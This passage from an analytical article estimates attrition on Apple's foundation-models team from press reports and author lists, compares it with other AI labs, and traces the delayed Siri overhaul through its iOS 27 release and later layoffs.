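The table seems fairly complete for the model builders, at least up to the end of 2025. When Peebles, Du and Meng left, Bloomberg reported that the AFM team had lost roughly 10 members, and the table has 10 by that point. Gurman's December article counted Pang, Gunter, Chu and "roughly a dozen other top AI researchers". The table has 11 others, not counting robotics and the two heads of search.

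Other writers' running counts differ slightly. In *The exodus from Apple’s artificial intelligence team continues*, Sellers counted seven people who had gone to Meta by September, not including Shuang Ma.

Bloomberg reported in January that well over a dozen researchers had left in six months. That count is harder to match, because the table has only nine who clearly left in that period, or 13 including the four whose dates are uncertain. Bloomberg may also have counted executives, or known of people it did not name.

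### The size of the AFM team

Bloomberg gave two sizes for the team. Gurman put it at roughly 100 people, but about three weeks later Bloomberg's story on Bowen Zhang described "several dozen engineers and researchers" in Cupertino and New York. Only a handful of people had left by then, so the team cannot have shrunk that much. The larger figure may include support staff or engineers who worked on the team's software, which would also explain why MacRumors put the core team at 50 to 60.

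Fortune later misreported the figure of 100. In December 2025, Smith (2025) wrote in *Apple is experiencing its biggest leadership shake-up since Steve Jobs died* that Pang had left for Meta and "took about 100 engineers with him", but 100 was roughly the number of people Pang had managed. Fortune had already published Gurman's report with the correct description in July.

Apart from Pang, only three people known to have been on the team went to Meta in 2025: Gunter, Lee and Bowen Zhang. Yun Zhu may have been a fourth. If 100 engineers had followed Pang, Zhifeng Chen would have had almost nobody left to manage, and four more AFM researchers could hardly have left Apple in January.

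### Working out an attrition rate

Companies usually state attrition as a yearly rate, so a count over a few months has to be converted. If d people leave a team of N in m months, and those who remain keep leaving at the same pace, the yearly rate is

1 − (1 − d/N)^(12/m)

Fifteen is a reasonable reading of "well over a dozen". If 15 people leave a team of 100 in six months, 85% remain. After another six months at the same rate, about 72% of the original team remains (0.85²), so the yearly loss is about 28%. It would be about 14% for a group of 200 and about 47% for a team of 55, which is in the middle of the MacRumors range.

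None of these is a measurement of attrition at Apple. Bloomberg's count was company-wide, so dividing it by the size of one team makes the rate too high. Counting only the named AFM members avoids that problem, but the result then depends heavily on which months are included:

| Period | Named AFM leavers | Yearly rate if the team had 100 people | Yearly rate if it had 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to early September 2025 | 10 | 34% | 55% |
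| August 2025 to January 2026 | 7 | 14% | 24% |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 14 | 20% | 36% |

The first row is high because it covers only the months of Meta's recruiting drive. It may also include one or two people who left before June. The last row is the fairest of the three, but it counts only people named in the press, and junior engineers' departures often go unreported.

Outsiders also cannot tell how far new hires made up for the losses, because Apple has not published headcounts for the team. A team that loses 14 people and hires 14 has a high attrition rate but has not shrunk. AppleInsider names Li Xiao, Christopher Fifty and Jun Xu as former Google researchers whom Apple hired for Chen's team, but does not say when they joined.

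### What the author lists add

Apple's own publications provide a check that does not depend on journalists' estimates of the team's size. Apple published *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* in July 2024 and another report with the same title a year later. The 2024 report credits about 155 people, grouped by the kind of work they did. It lists 37 under "Foundation Models", fewer than any of the later estimates of the AFM team. The team may have grown over the following year, or the heading may cover only its core.

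At least 36 of those 37 people are also listed as contributors to the 2025 report, so nearly all of the core group stayed long enough to work on the next generation of models. By the end of January 2026, news outlets had reported the departures of nine of the 37: Pang, Gunter, Lee, Weers, Bowen Zhang, Yap, Peebles, Du and Zirui Wang.

Nine out of 37 people is 24%, or about 17% a year over the 18 months since the 2024 report, but nearly all of the loss happened in the last eight months. This is probably the best available estimate because it is based on a fixed group of people, so new hires do not affect it. It is also a minimum, since anyone who left without publicity is counted as having stayed.

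The 2025 list is much less useful for measuring the loss because it has nearly 400 names and does not sort them by team. Thirteen of the people in the table are on it, about 3% of the names, but most of the other people listed presumably worked on data, testing, software or individual features.

Both lists credit people for work on a project, so they don't record exactly who was on the team. The 2025 report lists Gunter, who had left the month before it came out. Zhao Meng was on the AFM team, according to Bloomberg, but is in neither report. The 2024 report does not list three of the four researchers who left around January: Yinfei Yang, Haoxuan You and Bailin Wang.

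Matching people by name can also produce errors. The 2025 report credits a Yuanzhi Li, and Meta hired a researcher with the same name from OpenAI that July, but they may be different people.

### The argument that this was normal turnover

AppleInsider made the fullest case against treating the departures as a crisis, soon after Apple announced John Giannandrea's retirement. The site's writer began listing Apple's AI researchers from the company's published papers and stopped after 4 of 96 pages, with nearly 200 names. About a dozen notable departures in a year looked small against a group that large. Many of the senior people who left had been at Apple for six years or more, which the writer considered a normal time to move on. Junior AI staff in the industry sometimes change jobs after as little as nine months.

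In August, AppleInsider had said it was unclear whether Apple's losses were above Silicon Valley's usual high rate. It later pointed out that the public hears about departures far more often than about new hires, which is a good objection to any count based on news stories, including the table above. A reader who sees 22 departures and no arrivals will assume the team is shrinking, even if Apple was filling many of the jobs.

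The 200 names from research papers are the wrong group to compare with the AFM team, because Apple's researchers publish on many subjects and most of them do not build the models behind Apple Intelligence. The company could have hundreds of other AI researchers and still struggle to replace the people who knew how to train those models. The point about length of service applies to Gunter, who had been at Apple for eight years, but less to Pang, who had joined in 2021.

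The departures were concentrated in one part of the organisation. Of the 37 people the 2024 report lists under "Foundation Models", nine had left by January 2026. Of the roughly 118 others it credits, only Frank Chu and Shuang Ma are known to have left, which is less than 2%. The true gap is probably smaller, because reporters pay more attention to well-known model builders than to people who prepare data or test features, but it seems too large to be explained by press coverage alone.

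The people who left were also unusually senior. The 2024 report labels four of the 37 as leads. Pang was the overall lead, Gunter and Zirui Wang led the two main stages of training (pre-training and post-training, respectively), and Chong Wang led work on running the models efficiently. The first three left within about eight months, while Chong Wang has not been reported as leaving.

Losing a lead can harm a team far more than losing another engineer, because a lead decides which experiments the others run. Pang was one of 100 people on the team but had played a central part in setting its research direction. After Pang left, several members told Bloomberg that the team's future was unclear, according to The Star.

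The argument from seniority also has limits. Apple assigned the lead labels in 2024, and some of those roles may have changed before the people left. Capable deputies can take over, and a team that still has 28 of its 37 core members has not lost most of its experience. The figures support calling this a serious loss for the AFM team, but not "a broader collapse", as Gurman put it, if that means Apple no longer had enough people to build models.

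### Compared with other AI companies

No directly comparable figures exist for Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but two firms that track people's careers have published related ones. The most recent are from Zeki Data and were reported by Fortune (2026) in August. Zeki compares how many researchers and advanced engineers a company hires with how many leave. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, measures retention. It counted how many people hired at least two years earlier were still at the company at the end of their second year, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025).

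| Company | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Still employed after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% | 20% |

The last column assumes that people leave at a steady pace. For Anthropic, for example, it is 1 − √0.80.

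Zeki's ratio depends as much on hiring as on departures, so it is not an attrition rate. A lab of 100 people that hires 60 and loses 20 in a year has a ratio of 3 to 1 even though a fifth of its staff has left, while a stable lab that hires five and loses five has a ratio of only 1 to 1. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, which could mean that more people were leaving, the lab was hiring less, or both. Fortune also published the figure before the third quarter of 2026 had ended.

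SignalFire's percentages are closer to what is needed, but they also have problems. SignalFire (2025) draws on a system that tracks more than 650 million professionals, but the report came out in May 2025, before Meta's summer recruiting drive. It follows new employees, who tend to leave more readily than established ones, whereas Apple's 37 core contributors were already established. The figure for Meta appears to cover the whole company, most of which does not work on building AI models.

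Results for the same company can also differ by measure. In August 2025 SignalFire found that two engineers had joined Meta over the previous year for each one who left, as Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported. Zeki found a ratio of three to one for Meta's researchers and advanced engineers in 2025.

With those cautions, the losses from Apple's core group do not look extraordinary over the whole 18 months. The known losses, about 17% a year, are close to SignalFire's figure for OpenAI and higher than its figures for Anthropic and DeepMind, which gives the sceptics some support. But if all nine people left in the eight months from June 2025, the rate in that period was about 34% a year, higher than for any of the four companies in SignalFire's data. Any company would look worse if judged only on its worst eight months, though, and SignalFire's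 averages don't show such periods.

Apple's rivals were losing prominent people too. The Axios article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that in mid-2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work at DeepMind, went to Anthropic. Several of Meta's expensive recruits had also left quickly. Researchers told Axios they wanted computing power and influence over what they built, as well as money.

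Axios also reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. That figure includes people in all kinds of jobs who left over many years, and most of them probably never worked on AI at Apple. Only four of the 22 people in the table went directly from Apple to OpenAI.

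## What happened to Siri and its team after the report

On 11 February 2026, twelve days after first reporting the departures, Gurman reported that the new Siri had run into problems in testing. Apple had planned to release it in March with iOS 26.4, but was now considering spreading the features over later versions, some in iOS 26.5 in May and others in iOS 27 in September. Apple eventually released the new Siri in beta with iOS 27.

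### The February test versions

Gurman (2026) reported in *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* that the feature most likely to be delayed was Siri's use of personal data, which would let someone ask Siri to play a podcast that a friend had shared in an old text message. The most advanced app commands were also behind schedule. These would let a user tell Siri to find an image, edit it and send it to someone in one request.

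Employees testing iOS 26.5 said it contained all the features Apple had promised, including awareness of what was on the screen, according to MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026). But the features did not work reliably. Siri misread some requests, took too long over others, and cut people off when they spoke too quickly. It also passed some questions to ChatGPT that it should have been able to answer itself.

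Siri's test versions were already so slow in late 2025 that people working on them expected a delay of months, but Apple's executives did not want the release to slip past spring 2026. Apple kept its March target until at least January, and until shortly before Gurman's story it planned to unveil the new Siri in February.

Gurman suggested Apple's privacy rules might be one reason the personal-data features were taking longer. At a staff meeting the week before, Craig Federighi had said other companies typically log users' questions on their servers and use them for training. Apple relies on licensed and synthetic data instead. If its engineers cannot study real requests that failed, they presumably find some faults later than their rivals would, especially in a feature that searches people's messages.

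The iOS 26.5 test version also had a switch that let employees turn on a "preview" of the personal-data feature. Gurman took this as a sign that Apple might release the feature with a warning that it was unfinished.

### Apple's reply

Apple declined to comment to Bloomberg. The next day it told Steve Kovach of CNBC that it was still on track to launch the new Siri in 2026. 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* (2026) pointed out that Apple did not deny in that statement that the work had fallen behind schedule.

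Both statements could be true because they referred to different deadlines. March was an internal target, while Apple had promised customers the features in 2026 without ever naming a month. A feature delayed from March to September would still meet the public deadline.

Both also proved accurate. Gurman had written that some features might have to wait for iOS 27, and Apple did launch within the year. But Apple's reply gave no indication that the release was seven months away.

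9to5Mac thought Gurman's story had worried investors, because Apple's shares fell sharply the day after it appeared. On the day of the story, the shares had lost only part of an earlier gain and were still up 1.1% in mid-afternoon.

### From announcement to release

The February trouble concerned the features promised in 2024, not the chatbot-style Siri, code-named Campo, that Apple was also preparing for iOS 27. Siri AI, which Apple announced on 8 June, had the features of both, so Apple seems to have given up on releasing them in stages.

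Users can ask Siri AI to find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. They can ask follow-up questions, get answers from the web and return to earlier conversations in a separate Siri app. According to Apple, Siri AI can also draft messages in the style the user normally uses with each recipient, such as short bullet points for a manager. It can use personal data from other companies' apps only if their developers connect those apps to Spotlight, Apple's search system.

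Bloomberg Law's *Apple's AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) described the event as Apple's case that it could overcome "years of snags". Developers could test the software that day, and a public test version was available by mid-July. Apple released iOS 27 on 14 September, according to Pandey's *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you'll actually notice* (2026).

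Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, every iPhone from the 16 onwards, iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the latest iPad mini and the Vision Pro. It also works on recent Apple Watches with a suitable iPhone nearby. People who bought an iPhone 16 because of the 2024 advertising got the features on that phone almost two years after it went on sale.

At release, Siri AI worked only in English. Apple planned to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October, according to Gizmodo's *Here's When You Can Finally Download iOS 27 and Siri AI*. However, iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026) noted that Canadian French was not supported at launch.

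Apple met its 2026 deadline for Siri AI, but only for some of its customers. Siri AI was not available in China, where Apple was still dealing with regulators. In the European Union, Apple planned to offer it on Macs, watches and the Vision Pro, but not at first on iPhones or iPads. Apple said it was looking for a way to launch there that would protect users' privacy and security.

Apple also met the deadline with a product it called a beta. It gave no date for a finished version, according to BGR's *iOS 27 Release Date*. Like the "preview" switch in the February test versions, the beta label signals that people should expect mistakes.

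### What worked and what failed

Most of the detailed reviews come from July, when people were testing unfinished software. In Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It*, the reviewer asked about an upcoming flight to London, and Siri AI correctly found the departure and arrival times. This request was easier than Apple's 2024 example about Mom's flight, because the answer was in the reviewer's own email.

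Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* found Siri very good at turning an email into a calendar event with the details filled in, but worse at reminders. Siri would suggest creating a reminder from a text message, then leave the reviewer to type in everything.

The clearest failures involved older information. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better?* tested Siri AI by asking when a contact had last called. Siri AI replied that there was no record of any call, although there had been several in recent weeks. It also failed to find completed reminders about phoning an accountant.

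Siri may have answered incorrectly because call history and completed reminders were missing from the index it searches, which would be easier to fix than a fault in the model's reasoning. Even so, Siri should have said that it could not check. A user who did not remember the calls might have believed the answer.

Overall verdicts on the new Siri depended partly on what people wanted from it. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27's new Siri delivers in every single way I'd hoped for*, was delighted, and described himself as a casual user who mostly uses AI in place of web search. Engadget's Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, called it "practical but plain". A July column on MacStories referred to its "(many) current flaws" but argued that Apple always designs for ordinary consumers first and adds power for experts later. By September, Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September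 14* (2026) reported that the assistant could answer complex questions.

To compare these results with the success rates that Robby Walker gave the Siri team in March 2025, someone would have to run a large, fixed set of requests on the released software and count the failures. The few requests that individual reviewers tried are not enough.

### Compared with the promises of 2024

Apple delivered some version of all three promised features. Siri AI uses personal data, though the July tests suggest its reach was limited. It can also answer questions about what is on the screen. Apple's example in 2024 was adding an address from a text to a contact card, and in 2026 it was discussing a text about a potluck and then saving a recipe to the Notes app.

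The third promise was that Siri would act inside apps. In its June announcement, Apple mentions editing and sharing a set of photos, which is close to the command that was behind schedule in February. Apple does not make clear whether Siri can do both from a single request.

All of this was due by early 2025 and arrived about a year and a half late. Apple also released a chatbot and a separate Siri app, which were not in its 2024 plan. By 2026, people who used ChatGPT would probably have found an assistant without them dated.

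### Whether the departures hurt Siri

Apple released Siri AI seven and a half months after the news that the five had left. Google helped with the models, so the release is good evidence that Apple could finish the product with a strong supplier. Little can be inferred from it about whether the AFM team could have done it alone, with or without the people who left.

There seems to be no public evidence that the departures caused the delay, although the March target slipped within weeks of them. To connect the two, an outsider would need something like an internal schedule showing that a task stalled when the person responsible for it left, or a colleague's account of a fault that stayed unfixed because nobody else understood the code. Gurman knew about both the departures and the delay, and he did not link them in his February article.

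The timing also counts against a strong link between the departures and the delay. The software was already very slow in late 2025, and Bloomberg reported on 30 January that the departures had happened in "recent weeks", so the problem probably came before most of them. People working on Siri were then expecting a delay of months, and it turned out to be about six. The departures therefore seem to explain fairly little of the delay, although "months" is too vague to rule out some effect.

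Of the departures, Stuart Bowers's has the strongest circumstantial link to Siri's faults. He had been in charge of how Siri decides on its response, which roughly covers both misreading requests and handing them to ChatGPT unnecessarily. But a new system is likely to have such faults whoever runs it, and Gurman did not report whether they appeared before or after Bowers left.

The case is weaker for the four researchers. Three of them had worked on Manzano, a research model that generates images, and the test versions included an image-generation feature that employees found "finicky". But that feature used the same engine as Image Playground, an app Apple had already released. Apple also does not appear to have adopted the method from Bailin Wang's work on memory, which might otherwise seem related to the slow answers.

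The search team, which offers a rough comparison, had lost two leaders in the autumn of 2025, Walker and Ke Yang. Yet the test versions of both iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5 included a new web search tool, presumably the team's work, and Gurman thought it might still arrive on the earlier schedule. The change of leaders does not seem to have made search the most delayed part of the project, though search may simply have been the easier problem.

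Siri AI is a poor test of how much the four researchers mattered, because any harm from losing them would probably show up later, in models that were still at the research stage when they left. The main idea behind Core Advanced took 17 months to get from a research paper to Apple's announcement of the model. At that pace, ideas the four would have developed in early 2026 might have reached users in the second half of 2027.

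### The AFM team and Mike Rockwell

The AFM team's later hires and exits are hard to follow from outside Apple because they become news only when a reporter hears about them. The technical report that Apple promised in June could show how many of the 37 core members were still on the team for the third generation of models, if it lists contributors by type of work as the 2024 report did.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rockwell had considered leaving Apple, or becoming an adviser, as early as 2027. Besides his reservations about working for Federighi, he wanted a bigger job, according to MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Mike Rockwell Has Considered Leaving Apple*. Apple had once planned to give him a role close to chief technology officer, on the assumption that headsets and glasses would follow the iPhone, but that prospect faded when the Vision Pro sold poorly.

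In a further report on 8 November, Bloomberg said Rockwell might now give up Siri AI during 2027 or leave the company, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*. Amar Subramanya, who runs the model teams, would probably share the work with Sebastien Marineau, who reports to Federighi and is said to be a possible successor to him.

Gurman had expected the Siri overhaul to keep Rockwell at Apple. It has been less of a reason for him to stay since September, although the product is still in beta. The reported plan would also put part of Siri under the executive responsible for Apple's models, partly undoing the March 2025 separation.

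Rechsteiner was cautious about the report because Gurman had also written that Johny Srouji might leave, and Srouji stayed. The comparison is fair, but Srouji stayed to take a much bigger job. Rockwell reportedly wants a bigger job too, but Apple has not announced one for him.

John Ternus succeeded Cook as chief executive on 1 September, two weeks before the release of iOS 27, so Siri AI was largely developed under Cook. MacRumors listed several other senior people who might leave under Ternus, including Eddy Cue, the head of services. Cue has been at Apple for nearly four decades, so his retirement would be very different from a researcher's move to Meta.

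### The job cuts of August and November

Apple also laid off some of its Siri staff. In August 2026 it cut more than 200 jobs, about 100 of them in the Vision Pro organisation and another 100 in the Siri and software teams, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, *Apple cuts 200 jobs across Siri, Vision Pro teams* (2026). The second group included people from Intelligent Systems Experience, a team that works on some of the AI features on Apple's devices. *Apple lays off staffers ahead of CEO change* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the cuts as affecting jobs related to Siri and the Vision Pro, and doesn't mention that team. Probably well under 100 of the jobs cut were in Siri.

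Apple confirmed that it was realigning some teams. It said the change would affect "a limited number of existing roles" and create new ones, and that the people affected could apply for other jobs at the company. The figures came from unnamed sources.

According to Bloomberg, the new Siri's architecture required different expertise. For example, an engineer who maintained the old software for one kind of request, such as setting alarms, might have much less to do once a language model interprets every request. This example is hypothetical, as Bloomberg did not describe individual jobs.

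On 22 November Gurman reported that Apple's recent Siri layoffs had affected people working on the assistant's older infrastructure but spared those building its newer AI systems, according to Charlton (2026), in *Gurman*. MacTechNews' *Gurman über Siri-Entlassungen und Probleme hinter den Kulissen* concluded that the cuts did not mean Apple was scaling back its AI plans. That seems right, since a company scaling back AI would be unlikely to spare its newest AI teams.

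Counting the layoffs with the departures of 2025 and January 2026 would make the loss of sought-after researchers look several times larger than it was. In the layoffs, Apple cut roles it decided it no longer needed, whereas it had tried to keep at least some of its model builders with raises. The layoffs could still lead to more resignations, because people who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may be more willing to talk to recruiters.

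More cuts may follow. In September, Ternus was reportedly planning to make small layoffs in large teams and cancel some projects (AppleInsider, *Small layoffs and budget cuts are hitting Apple, with more expected*, 2026).

Apple has also been trying to develop software faster and to spread major releases through the year, but Gurman wrote in November that employees had yet to notice much difference. Federighi's department uses an internal calendar, with slots labelled A to G, to assign each piece of work to a particular software version. This can lengthen short delays. In February, for example, a Siri feature that needed only a few more weeks after iOS 26.4 would have had to wait until May.
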